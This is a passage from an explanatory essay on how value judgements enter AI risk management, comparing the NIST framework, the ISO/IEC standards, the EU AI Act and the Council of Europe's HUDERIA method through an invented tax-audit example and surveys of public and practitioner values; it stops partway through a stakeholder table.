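# Building stakeholder and ethical values into AI risk management

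## How value judgements enter AI risk management

AI risk management is how an organisation finds, assesses, reduces and monitors the harm its AI systems may cause. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and public offices use them to pick out cases that deserve an official's attention. The risk management methods are older than the systems. In the 1970s, nuclear experts tried to estimate how likely a catastrophic accident was and whether the danger was controllable. Smoking, food safety and global warming raised similar questions, and a general science of risk emerged in the 1980s, as Wilson, Kang and colleagues recount in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026). Standards bodies have since written the methods down for organisations of every kind and, more recently, for AI.

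AI risk management depends on value judgements, although much of it looks purely technical because it produces registers, scores and thresholds. Before it can begin, somebody must decide what counts as harm, whose harm counts, how much of it is acceptable and what the organisation may give up to avoid it. A value is something people hold to be important in life, and the values that concern AI are mostly ethical ones such as privacy, fairness or autonomy. The relevant values are those of the stakeholders, who are the people who use an AI system, feel its effects or have some other claim on how it works. Wilson and colleagues adopt a definition from risk science in which risk concerns uncertain consequences for "something that humans value", so there is no risk to measure unless something of value is at stake.

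### The cycle and its vocabulary

The usual sequence of steps comes from *Risk management* (2018), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for any organisation and any type of risk. An organisation starts by setting the context, which means stating the system's purpose, the limits of its own responsibility and the criteria it will use to judge risk. It then identifies what could go wrong, assesses how likely and how serious each possibility is, and compares the result with its criteria. Where a risk is too high, it treats the risk by changing the system or the way people use it. Once the system is running, the organisation monitors what happens. The steps form a loop, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how a risk that is still unacceptable after treatment is assessed again.

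Five terms recur throughout. Risk is the likelihood of an event combined with the severity of its consequences. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that an organisation or society will accept in pursuit of a goal. A requirement states what a system must do or avoid, precisely enough for someone to check. A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or corrects a breach of a requirement. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Some nearly always does, partly because, as ISO notes, controls do not always have the effect their designers assumed.

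### An invented tax office

A hypothetical tax office receives 10,000 returns a year, of which 400 are seriously wrong. Its staff can audit 1,000. If they chose returns at random, they would expect to catch 40 of the seriously wrong ones. To catch more, the office is considering a model that ranks returns by how likely they are to contain a serious error, so that auditors can start at the top of the list.

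If the office used its full capacity, even a flawless model that put all 400 wrong returns at the top would leave 600 audits for people who had filled in their forms correctly. The choice of model affects which people with correct returns are audited, but some will be audited at that capacity whichever model is used.

Four parties have an interest in the choice. The tax office wants to collect what the law says people owe, with the staff it has. Filers want the office to leave them alone if they have done nothing wrong, and to treat them like everyone else if it audits them. The auditors will have to work from the model's list and defend it to the people they visit. The wider public depends on the services that taxes pay for. The values at stake are revenue, equal treatment and privacy. A requirement on privacy might read "the model uses no data except the return itself". A filter that blocks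 all other databases would be a control, and the chance that an employee gets around it would be part of the residual risk.

The example is invented, but tax authorities face the same problem. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) examines audit selection at the US Internal Revenue Service, where the algorithmic part of the process has historically been a model that predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported. Budget cuts halved the overall audit rate, from 1% of individual returns in 2010 to 0.5% in 2016. The rate for people earning between $1 million and $5 million fell further, from about 8% to 2.2%. The study compared audits with actual misreporting at each income level and found that the two did not match.

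### What each step takes for granted

Value judgements enter AI risk management when an organisation sets the context. According to Ziosi and colleagues, this step determines which kinds of impact get attention, which stakeholders the organisation engages and how it will measure success. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", but does not specify whose objectives. If the invented office's only objective is revenue, it counts the few hours of staff time lost to a needless audit, but not the filer's lost week and sleepless nights. If equal treatment is also an objective, the office has to ask who receives the needless audits. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that such choices tend to follow prevailing ideas about whose interests matter most, and so tend to leave out people on the margins.

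The next step, identifying what could go wrong, depends on a definition of harm. The standard definition in product safety, given in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), covers only injury to people's health and damage to property or the environment. An office using it would record little about unequal audits or a model that reads filers' bank records. The European Union's 2024 AI Act adds harm to fundamental rights, including data protection and non-discrimination. Two equally careful teams would therefore identify different risks if they used different definitions.

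In risk assessment, even likelihood depends on a choice. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on which event is assigned a probability. A single interaction is usually unlikely to do harm, but the chance that at least one does harm during a year may be large. In the invented example, an accurate filer has a one-in-ten chance of an audit this year under random selection. Over ten years of independent draws, the chance of at least one audit is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The chance that the office will audit some accurate filer this year is 100%, because it has more audits than wrong returns. All three figures are correct, and Gasiola and colleagues call picking whichever interpretation suits the organisation "risk hacking". One of their examples is a firm that estimates likelihood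 only from harms it has observed, which gives it a reason to observe as little as possible.

The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of event to count. *Science, Values, and Risk* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997) gives the example of American coal mines, which between 1950 and 1970 became much safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by deaths per employee. A government that needs a certain amount of coal will prefer the first measure, and a union leader the second. The tax office can likewise count needless audits per error found, which measures its own efficiency, or per accurate filer in each income group.

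Severity is harder still, because harms have no natural common unit. Money works well enough for lost revenue, and courts have extended it to privacy. An EU court awarded one person €400 after the European Commission unlawfully transferred his data abroad. But when the Commission assessed the likely effects of the AI Act, it concluded that nobody could quantify the impact on fundamental rights, at least in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by seriousness instead of pricing them. This is a sensible way to avoid needing a common unit, but somebody still has to decide whether an intrusion into private records is more serious than a given loss to the treasury.

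Treatment can rarely reduce a risk to zero, so the organisation needs a tolerance at which to stop. Testing cannot determine that tolerance. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that an acceptable failure rate does not follow from a system's behaviour or the data behind it, so somebody outside the development team has to set the rate in advance. In practice the number often comes from habit. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a selection process looks unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Wilson and colleagues trace the figure to legal precedent and tradition, and report no empirical evidence that 0.8 marks unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would. The people who bear the residual risk may also have no part in setting the tolerance. In the invented example, the office sets it, but the risk falls on the accurate filers.

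Deciding what to measure also involves value judgements. The tax office's accounts already show recovered tax, but someone has to decide to record the share of accurate filers in each income group who are audited. The office also won't learn about the errors its model misses unless it uses some of its 1,000 audits on returns the model rates as safe, which reduces the revenue it recovers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Framing Risk* (2023) that measures of harm can oversimplify, be gamed or miss differences between groups. The choice of baseline matters too, and Ziosi and colleagues describe how developers who compare each new system only with the previous one may let total risk rise without noticing.

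### Why a risk score cannot make these judgements

Many organisations condense the assessment into a single number. They multiply the likelihood of each harmful event by its severity and, if they want a total for the system, add up the products:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is an event, P(E) is its probability and s(E) is its severity. The formula is impartial in the sense that it treats every entry alike, but someone has to assign the severities. In the invented tax office under random selection, 360 of the 10,000 returns would be wrong but escape audit, and 960 would be accurate but audited. The table scores these two events on two severity scales, which differ only in whether a needless audit counts for one point or two.

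| Event | Likelihood per return | Severity, scale A | Score A | Severity, scale B | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error escapes audit | 3.6% | 5 | 0.180 | 5 | 0.180 |
| Accurate filer receives an audit | 9.6% | 1 | 0.096 | 2 | 0.192 |

On scale A, missed errors are the bigger risk, so the office should look for a model that catches more of them. On scale B, needless audits are the bigger risk, so the office might do better to audit fewer people. The facts about the returns are the same in both cases. Better evidence would help somewhat, since the office could find out how many hours an audit takes from a filer, or how many people lose sleep over one. But it would still have to decide how much lost revenue those hours are worth.

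Even if everyone agreed on the severities, multiplying probability by severity would still bring in a view about how to spread risk. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so the formula selects the first, although many people would think it unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person. The product also leaves out whether people agreed to the risk and who benefits from it. Putting severity first instead of using the simple product is also a value judgement. Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as doing this, since it prohibits some uses, such as live facial recognition by police in public places (with narrow exceptions), however small the probability of harm in a given case.

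Scores are still useful because they let an organisation compare many risks and treat similar cases the same way, which is hard to do by intuition. But Ziosi and colleagues note the danger of false precision, where a figure such as 0.192 hides the uncertainty and opinion that went into it.

### Stakeholder values and ethical values

If the formula cannot supply the value judgements, people have to make them, and they can draw on two kinds of values. Stakeholder values are what people actually consider important. An organisation learns these facts by asking and observing, and it can get them wrong. Ethical values are those that one can justify to everyone affected, including those who fare worst. Establishing them requires argument, and counting how many people hold them is not enough.

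Stakeholder values and ethical values can conflict. In the invented example, most filers might be happy for the office to aim its audits at recent immigrants, even though immigrants' returns are no less accurate than anyone else's. A well-run survey would record this preference accurately, but the office still couldn't justify the extra audits to an immigrant who asked why she should face more of them than her neighbour. A framework that only collected opinions would build the majority's prejudice into the system.

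People disagree about what makes a risk justifiable to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requiring each person's actual consent would let any resident stop anyone else from driving through town. Philosophers have therefore asked what people would agree to if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average. The encyclopedia's view is that neither thought experiment probably helps much with real risks, and that a test of fair exchange is better. Under that test, exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Random tax audits pass fairly easily, because every filer has the same chance of being audited and benefits when others pay what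 they owe. Using a model to choose whom to audit is harder to justify if most of the needless audits fall on one group.

If an organisation leaves value judgements to experts in ethics and risk, those experts can misjudge what an outcome means to the people who experience it. Kunreuther and Slovic report that experts tend to equate risk with expected deaths per year, while the public also considers dread, fairness, control and the effect on future generations. Critics of the public's view attribute the difference to ignorance, which surely explains some of it. Better information would correct a tax filer who wrongly believes that the tax office audits half of all returns. But it would not change the mind of a filer who would accept a higher chance of audit so long as rich and poor faced the same chance, because she has made no mistake about the facts. Officials who had never spoken to her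 might assume that she cared only about her chance of being audited.

So a framework needs evidence about what stakeholders value, a way to test what they say against what the organisation could defend to each of them, and someone to decide when the two conflict. Richter, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Centric AI*, recommend that organisations state their non-negotiable values early, for each setting in which they use a system, and name who has the authority to settle trade-offs. In the invented tax office, a data scientist can estimate how much extra revenue a model would bring in if the office tolerated unequal audit rates. But someone who answers to the filers and the public should decide whether to tolerate those rates before anyone trains the model.

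## What the main frameworks ask organisations to do about values

The US government offers a voluntary guide, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). ISO and IEC, its sister body for electrical standards, publish standards that outside auditors can certify a company against. The European Union has written risk management into law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has published a method for assessing how AI affects people's rights. All of them direct attention to people outside the organisation, but they differ on who picks the values, whether anyone has to consult the people affected, and what happens when an assessment finds something bad.

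### Where stakeholders enter the NIST framework

The NIST framework starts from a list of values, which it calls the characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. The practical part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work into four functions. Govern covers the organisation's policies and responsibilities, map covers its understanding of a system's setting and effects, measure covers its tests, and manage covers its response to what it finds. The functions are broken down into 72 numbered outcomes, each describing something an organisation should have in place. Organisations may choose which outcomes to adopt rather than treat them as a checklist.

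Stakeholders' values enter the NIST AI Risk Management Framework through a handful of its subcategories. Govern 5.1 calls for policies to collect, weigh and use feedback on how a system might affect individuals and society. The feedback has to come from outside the team that built or deployed the system, but it can come from inside the organisation, so a tax office could count a memo from its own legal department. Govern 5.2 calls for a regular way to bring "adjudicated feedback" into the design, meaning comments that someone has sorted and judged to deserve action. The organisation chooses that person and the standard they apply. Map 5.2 also calls for the organisation to assign staff to keep in regular contact with the relevant people, and to record how it uses their reports of good, bad and unforeseen effects.

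These conversations should produce requirements under Map 1.6. NIST gives the example "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". This is a reasonable statement of a value, but nobody could check it as written, and it leaves out most of the people the invented office's model would affect. The model's users are the auditors, not the filers whose records it reads, so an office that copied the example word for word could protect only its own staff. Under Manage 1.4, organisations document the residual risk to end users and to whoever acquires the system next, which also leaves out the filers.

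Other outcomes do address people who never use the system. Map 5.1 covers the likelihood and size of each impact, including impacts on communities and society. Measure 3.3 calls for the organisation to give affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against results, and to build what it learns into its evaluation metrics. Of the 72 outcomes, Measure 3.3 is probably the most useful to a taxpayer who files accurately but faces her third audit in a row, because it would give her a way to report the problem and appeal.

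The framework refers repeatedly to "relevant AI actors". It takes its definition of AI actors from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which covers those with an active role in an AI system's life cycle. Some outcomes explicitly include affected communities among the relevant actors, but Map 1.6 and Map 5.2 don't explain the phrase. An organisation can therefore interpret it broadly or narrowly and still claim to follow the framework.

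### Consultation that depends on the organisation's own tolerance

Under Measure 1.1, organisations choose metrics for the most significant risks first and document any risk they will not or cannot measure. The documentation is valuable because, if the invented office had good figures on revenue but none on distress, it would have to record that it was not measuring distress, and an outsider could ask why. Which risks count as most significant depends on how many points the office has already decided to give a needless audit.

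Under Measure 1.3, people who did not build the system, whether internal experts or independent assessors, help check the measurements in regular assessments. Organisations also consult domain experts, users and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". The organisation sets that tolerance itself under Map 1.5, and no outcome requires it to ask the people who bear the risk how much they would accept.

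This makes the arrangement circular. An organisation that tolerates high risk has less reason to consult stakeholders, so it is less likely to hear that its tolerance is too high. If the hypothetical tax office decides to accept large differences in audit rates between rich and poor, then by that standard it need not consult low-income filers, who would be the most likely to object. A more cautious office would consult them, even though it has less to learn from them.

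Some flexibility seems reasonable, since a company that runs a spam filter should not have to hold public hearings. NIST notes that engagement may vary with a system's level of risk, the make-up of the internal team and the organisation's policies. But proportionality only requires effort to grow with the possible harm to other people, which is different from how much harm the organisation is willing to tolerate. The invented office could keep consultation proportionate by tying it to the number of filers affected and the seriousness of the effect, whatever its own tolerance for harm.

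The American Civil Liberties Union, a US advocacy group, asked for a more radical change in its comments on the framework's second draft. ACLU (2022) objected that affected communities had only a "consultative" role and argued that they should be key decision-makers. It also asked for ways to opt out without penalty, correct false information and contest decisions, and for more guidance on whether to build an AI system at all. Version 1.0 meets some of these requests. It provides for the appeals in Measure 3.3, and Manage 2.1 has organisations consider alternatives that do not use AI. It also includes an early decision on whether to go ahead, but still gives affected communities no share in that decision.

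It is not obvious that they should. The 10,000 filers in the invented example would disagree with one another, and whoever spoke for them might represent very few. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about risk, so at least someone is accountable. A greater weakness is that none of the framework's 72 outcomes has an organisation tell people what it did with their comments. A filer who objected would not know whether the executive had a good reason for overruling her or had never seen her letter.

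### A pass condition for safety, but not for privacy or fairness

The outcomes on testing are stricter for safety than for privacy or fairness. A system passes Measure 2.6 only if the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe, that its residual risk stays within the risk tolerance and that it can fail safely. Measure 2.10 only requires the organisation to examine and document privacy risk, and Measure 2.11 requires it to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results.

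Suppose the model in the invented example picks 1,000 returns for audit, and 700 of them are accurate. Half of the 9,600 accurate filers have lower incomes and half have higher incomes, but the lower-income half receives 525 of the needless audits and the higher-income half receives 175. An accurate filer with a lower income therefore has an 11% chance of an audit, three times that of an accurate filer with a higher income. The office satisfies Measure 2.11 once it has calculated and documented these figures. The manage function requires the office to decide whether to proceed and how to respond to its priority risks, but it allows the office to respond by accepting a risk.

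The safety condition is softer than it appears, because the organisation sets the tolerance its system has to meet. But it still requires somebody to commit to a limit and hold back a system that exceeds it. Defenders of the looser wording on fairness usually argue that nobody agrees on how to measure fairness, so any national threshold would be as arbitrary as the 80% rule in American employment law. This is a good reason for NIST not to prescribe a number, but it doesn't explain why each organisation shouldn't have to choose its own limit, as it does for safety. An organisation can still do so voluntarily. For example, the invented office could decide before training its model that no income group's rate of needless audits may exceed another's by more than half.

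### The revision of the NIST framework

In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from the framework. NIST now reports this recommendation at the top of the framework's online version, along with a notice that a revision is under way.

A literal reading of the instruction would change few of the 72 outcomes. Govern 3 would have to change because it gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". Govern 3.1, on making decisions with a diverse team, and Map 1.2, on demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context, would probably have to change too. No outcome mentions misinformation or climate change by name. A broader reading could also reach Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, and Measure 2.12, on environmental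 impact. Removing the wording about diverse teams might have little effect on the invented tax office's filers, but removing the fairness outcome as well would take away the office's main prompt to compare audit rates.

In an announcement dated 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) presented a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and invited public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications. As Dickey (2026) explains in *AI by any other name?*, the order keeps the existing statutory definition for now, so the new term covers the same systems as the old one. The illustration with the announcement shows the same four functions as version 1.0. A comparison of the two versions would naturally start with Govern 3, Map 1.2 and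 Measure 2.11, which would show how broadly NIST had interpreted its instruction.

The White House justified the revision on free-speech grounds. In its plan, it argues that people will learn, work and follow the news through AI systems, that government policy should not interfere with free expression in them, and that the systems the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) recounts the argument in a related executive order that DEI distorts facts about race and sex and so makes AI less reliable. Supporters can also argue that a company told to treat misinformation as a risk may suppress claims that are merely unpopular or that later turn out to be true.

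They can also reasonably argue that an elected government has more authority than workshop participants to decide which social aims a federal document should promote. Version 1.0 was developed through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. That process was open by the standards of technical bodies, but it favoured people with the time and professional interest to take part. The framework is also voluntary, so a company that cares about the deleted subjects can continue to manage them.

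Critics answer that a chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date does the same damage whether or not a framework mentions the risk. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) advises that organisations which have relied on the framework may have to supplement it if they want to keep guarding against these risks. Large companies can do this easily enough, but small ones may not notice that anything has been removed. Organisations that write their own supplements will also lose some of the common vocabulary that made a shared framework useful. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also doubts the federal plan's wider case for deregulation, since the United States has little red tape to remove compared with the EU.

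Federal policy still reflects values after the change. Arnold & Porter note that language models sold to the federal government will have to display truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Both are values, though many people would endorse them, and somebody will have to decide what counts as neutral. Officials also chose the 2023 list of characteristics, even if they had consulted widely first.

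The two sides disagree about which values belong in the framework and who has the standing to choose them. Neither dispute has a technical answer. An organisation that uses the framework can borrow its method but should write down its own values, and its reasons for them, in a separate document. If the hypothetical tax office commits to equal treatment only by promising to follow NIST, that commitment may change with the framework's next edition, without the filers having any say.

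### The ISO/IEC standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, leaves the choice of values to the organisation but is stricter about procedure. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. An organisation that wants a certificate must meet all the main clauses, whereas it can choose among NIST's outcomes. The certificate applies to the management system, so it gives a buyer little evidence of whether a given model treats people fairly.

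The organisation first determines which "interested parties", ISO's term for stakeholders, are relevant, what they require and which of those requirements it will address. It can do this without meeting any of them. The invented tax office could infer what filers want from the tax code and old complaints, and an auditor might well accept the result.

The standard also requires an impact assessment, a documented study of a system's possible consequences for individuals, groups and societies. The organisation has to take the results into account when it assesses risk. This partly fills a gap in ISO's general definition of risk, which doesn't specify whose objectives count. Even if the invented office's only objective were revenue, it would have to include the filer's lost week in its impact assessment. The office would still decide how much weight to give that week, because each organisation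 sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, some of which concern effects on individuals and society. The organisation must give its reasons for including or leaving out each one in a "statement of applicability". Another annex suggests optional objectives such as fairness, privacy and safety. This flexibility suits a standard meant for organisations as different as hospitals and toy makers. But two certified organisations may have made quite different commitments, so comparing them requires their statements of applicability as well as their certificates.

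ISO/IEC 42005, which followed in 2025, gives guidance on the impact assessment. It recommends recording the system's purpose and data, the people it affects directly and indirectly, the possible benefits and harms to them, and the system's foreseeable misuses. It also advises organisations to set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses and to decide who must approve the result. If the invented office set a threshold before seeing its audit figures, the threshold would be harder to relax afterwards. Neither standard gives a detailed method for turning a value into a design, which a separate engineering standard, IEEE 7000, covers.

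### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets the values that organisations must consider, rather than letting them choose. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems, roughly the companies that develop them, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. These fundamental rights are the ones in the EU's own charter, so a provider cannot leave discrimination out of its assessment because its board is unconcerned about it.

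The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has defined beforehand, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. It then reduces the risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, but the Act does not set an acceptable level. Article 9 does not require providers to consult the people affected. One of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory and not binding, encourages providers to involve experts and external stakeholders "when relevant".

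Article 27 separately requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and what harm they may suffer. It must also set out its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the national supervisor.

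Involving the affected groups is optional here too. A recital suggests that organisations could involve the groups' representatives, independent experts and civil society groups. The European Parliament's 2023 version of the law would have required most organisations to seek input from such representatives and from bodies such as equality agencies, and to allow six weeks for replies. It would also have barred an organisation from using the system if it could not find a way to mitigate the risks it had identified. The final Article 27 contains neither rule. As with fairness under the NIST framework, an organisation can complete the assessment, report a serious risk and still use the system, unless another law stops it.

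Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and decisions on welfare benefits, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 27 covers only the listed uses, so it applies from December 2027.

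The European Commission gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. It had asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025, including one on risk management, but the drafting overran. The risk management standard matters because Article 9 gives little detail. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's official journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. ISO's existing standards are not an easy substitute, because they let an organisation manage risk to its own objectives, while Article 9 is about risk to other people.

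The duties also have gaps in scope. An office that used a model to decide on welfare benefits would need to carry out an assessment under Article 27, because the system would be high-risk. The invented tax office very likely would not, even if it were in the EU. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include choosing tax returns for audit, and a recital states that systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement systems. The office would still come under data protection law, which requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. But that law requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned only "where appropriate", so the office's filers would have to rely on that phrase to be consulted.

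### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method

HUDERIA emphasises consultation more than the other frameworks do, but nobody is obliged to use it. A Council of Europe committee adopted the method in November 2024 to support the Council's treaty on AI. The name is short for a risk and impact assessment "from the point of view of human rights, democracy and the rule of law", which are also the values it uses. States that join the treaty must have AI risks assessed, but they may choose another method.

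The work has four parts. An organisation first examines the system and its setting for features that could endanger rights, and decides whether AI is suitable at all and how thorough the rest of the assessment should be. It then plans how to engage stakeholders. As part of this, it identifies who might be affected and who is especially vulnerable, and team members consider how their own backgrounds limit what they are likely to notice, an exercise called positionality reflection. In the invented tax office, a team of salaried officials might realise that none of them had ever had to reconstruct a year of cash income for an auditor, which would give them a reason to find a street trader who had.

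The assessment itself rates each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scale is how grave the harm is for a person, and scope is how many people it reaches. Rating these separately preserves information that a single severity score loses. In the invented example, a needless audit is fairly mild and soon over, but it happens to hundreds of people a year. A leak of one filer's medical expenses affects only one person, but nobody can undo it. Finally, the organisation draws up a mitigation plan, in which it prioritises avoiding harm, then reducing it, then compensating people afterwards.

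HUDERIA does not specify how much engagement is enough, and an organisation can scale it down for a system that looks harmless in the first analysis. The organisation's own staff make that analysis before they have consulted anyone. This is a milder form of the problem with NIST's Measure 1.3, since the depth of consultation at least depends on the danger to other people's rights. But a team that misjudges the danger at the start may never consult the people who could have corrected the mistake.

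### The frameworks compared

The table sets the frameworks side by side. "Left to the organisation" lists the main value judgements that each of them does not make.

| Framework | Status | Source of the values | Consulting affected people | Main documents | Left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Voluntary; successor in draft | List of trustworthy characteristics | Depends on the organisation's risk tolerance | Records of risks, tolerances, tests and feedback | Which outcomes to adopt; all tolerances |
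| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 | Voluntary; auditors certify against 42001 | The organisation, with suggested objectives | Must determine their needs, but need not ask them | Impact assessment; statement of applicability | Which parties are relevant; risk criteria |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Encouraged in a recital | Risk management records; test results | What residual risk is acceptable |
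| AI Act, Article 27 | Binding from December 2027, mainly on public services | Fundamental rights | Optional, under a recital | Impact assessment; notice to the supervisor | Whether to go ahead despite the risks |
| HUDERIA | Voluntary guidance | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A planned part of the method, scaled to the risk | Context analysis; impact assessment; mitigation plan | How much engagement is enough |

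## Deciding whose values count

The frameworks tell organisations to consider relevant people or interested parties, but mostly leave them to work out who those are. Surveys suggest that if an organisation skipped this step and relied on its developers to imagine what everyone else would want, the developers would often get it wrong, even though they are members of the public too.

### Where developers and the public differ

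*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared a sample of Americans matched to the census (516 people) with crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online (607), and people who work on AI (140). These counts exclude respondents who failed attention checks. Respondents picked the five most important of 12 values, rated some values for particular systems, such as a bank's loan model, and chose between conflicting values.

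In the census-matched group, 76% put safety in their top five values, and over 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often. Yet when practitioners rated the values one at a time, they scored most of them lower than the public did, including fairness. After adjustment for background and type of system, the differences were modest, at 6 to 10 points on a 100-point scale for five of the seven values, with no clear difference for performance or autonomy.

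On its own, the hypothetical tax office's development team might therefore work hard on equal treatment and neglect privacy, when many filers would prefer the reverse. Hiring a more diverse team would probably help only a little. Women and Black respondents rated most of the values higher than others did, and both groups were less common among the practitioners, but Jakesch and colleagues calculate that this explained only about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. Most of the practitioners came from an open call on Twitter, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole profession.

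Newer studies also find wide gaps, although they measure attitudes to AI rather than rankings of values. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* draws on a 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults and a separate survey of experts. eWeek reported that 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts, though both groups wanted more personal control over it. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners in 2025. Only 4% of the public thought companies should be able to train models on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 31% of practitioners. In the same survey, 83% of the public and 46% of practitioners thought AI's current effect on society was negative.

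Practitioners may not reason from values. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, presented three hypothetical dilemmas to 11 people who build, market or sell AI agents. Most of them rarely appealed to any of the 12 values in the earlier survey, and many argued instead from the law, company policy or the customer's wishes. One engineer compared AI to a note-taking program, saying nobody would blame the program if a user planned a robbery with it. Eleven interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that surveys that present people with a list of values may overstate how much those values guide their work.

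None of these studies shows that the public is right. Jakesch and colleagues suggest asking practitioners to justify any choice that goes against a widely held preference. This seems a good rule, because the invented office could still refuse a majority that wanted to aim audits at immigrants, as long as it gave its reasons.

### Drawing up the list

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) limits stakeholders to people with something at risk, because a list of everyone who affects an organisation's work or is affected by it would never end. It argues that naming categories is not enough, and looks at how much power each group has and how urgent its claim is. In the invented tax office, the company that supplies the model has plenty of power but no urgent claim, while an accurate filer facing her third audit has an urgent claim but little power.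 If the office ranked stakeholders by power alone, it would spend most of its time on those who least needed its attention, such as the supplier.

Direct stakeholders interact with the system, and are easy to find because they have accounts or contracts. Indirect stakeholders are affected by the system without using it, and often have more to lose. *Which Humans?* (2025) gives the example of American child welfare, where officials use algorithms to help decide where to place a child. The child doesn't use the software but has to move because of the decision. The same work recommends starting from the problem rather than assuming that AI is the solution, which also changes which stakeholders an organization identifies. If the invented office asks which model to buy, it will think of data scientists and auditors, but if it asks why 400 returns a year are seriously wrong, it may also think of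 the people who design the tax form and the advisers who help people fill it in.

People who never chose to be subject to a system need particular care. If enough viewers cancel a film service because they dislike its recommendations, the company will notice. Tax filers cannot switch to another tax office, so the office gets no such warning and has to ask for their views.

Future users are harder to consult because nobody can interview them yet. They include people who will file for the first time next year and staff at any other agency that later borrows the model. The invented office could talk to similar people, such as this year's first-time filers, and review the list of stakeholders whenever the model's purpose changes.

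Some groups are too small to show up in averages. Suppose that 60 of the invented office's 9,600 accurate filers are foster carers, and that the model wrongly treats their allowances as undeclared income. If 30 of its 700 needless audits are of foster carers, each has a 50% chance of a needless audit, but the overall rate is only 7.3% with them and 7.0% without. Splitting the figures by income would not reveal the problem either. If all the foster carers were in the lower-income half, that half's rate would be 10.9% with them and 10.4% without. The office would probably learn of the problem only if it had put foster carers on its list or if one of them complained.

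The list should also record which groups the organisation left out and why. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that had involved outsiders. Some gave reasons for leaving a group out. One, which built a tool for healthcare workers, did not recruit patients because they were hard to engage and had a less direct relationship to the tool. Because the project recorded that reason, a reader can dispute it on the grounds that patients live with the results. Other projects documented so little that Kim and colleagues could not tell how they had found their participants. NIST already has organisations document the risks they will not measure, and the case for documenting the groups they leave out is just as strong.

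The invented office's list might begin like this:

| Group | Link to the model | What they have at risk | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Direct | Having to defend choices they cannot explain | Include |
| Model supplier | Direct | Its contract | Technical questions only, because it profits from a sale |
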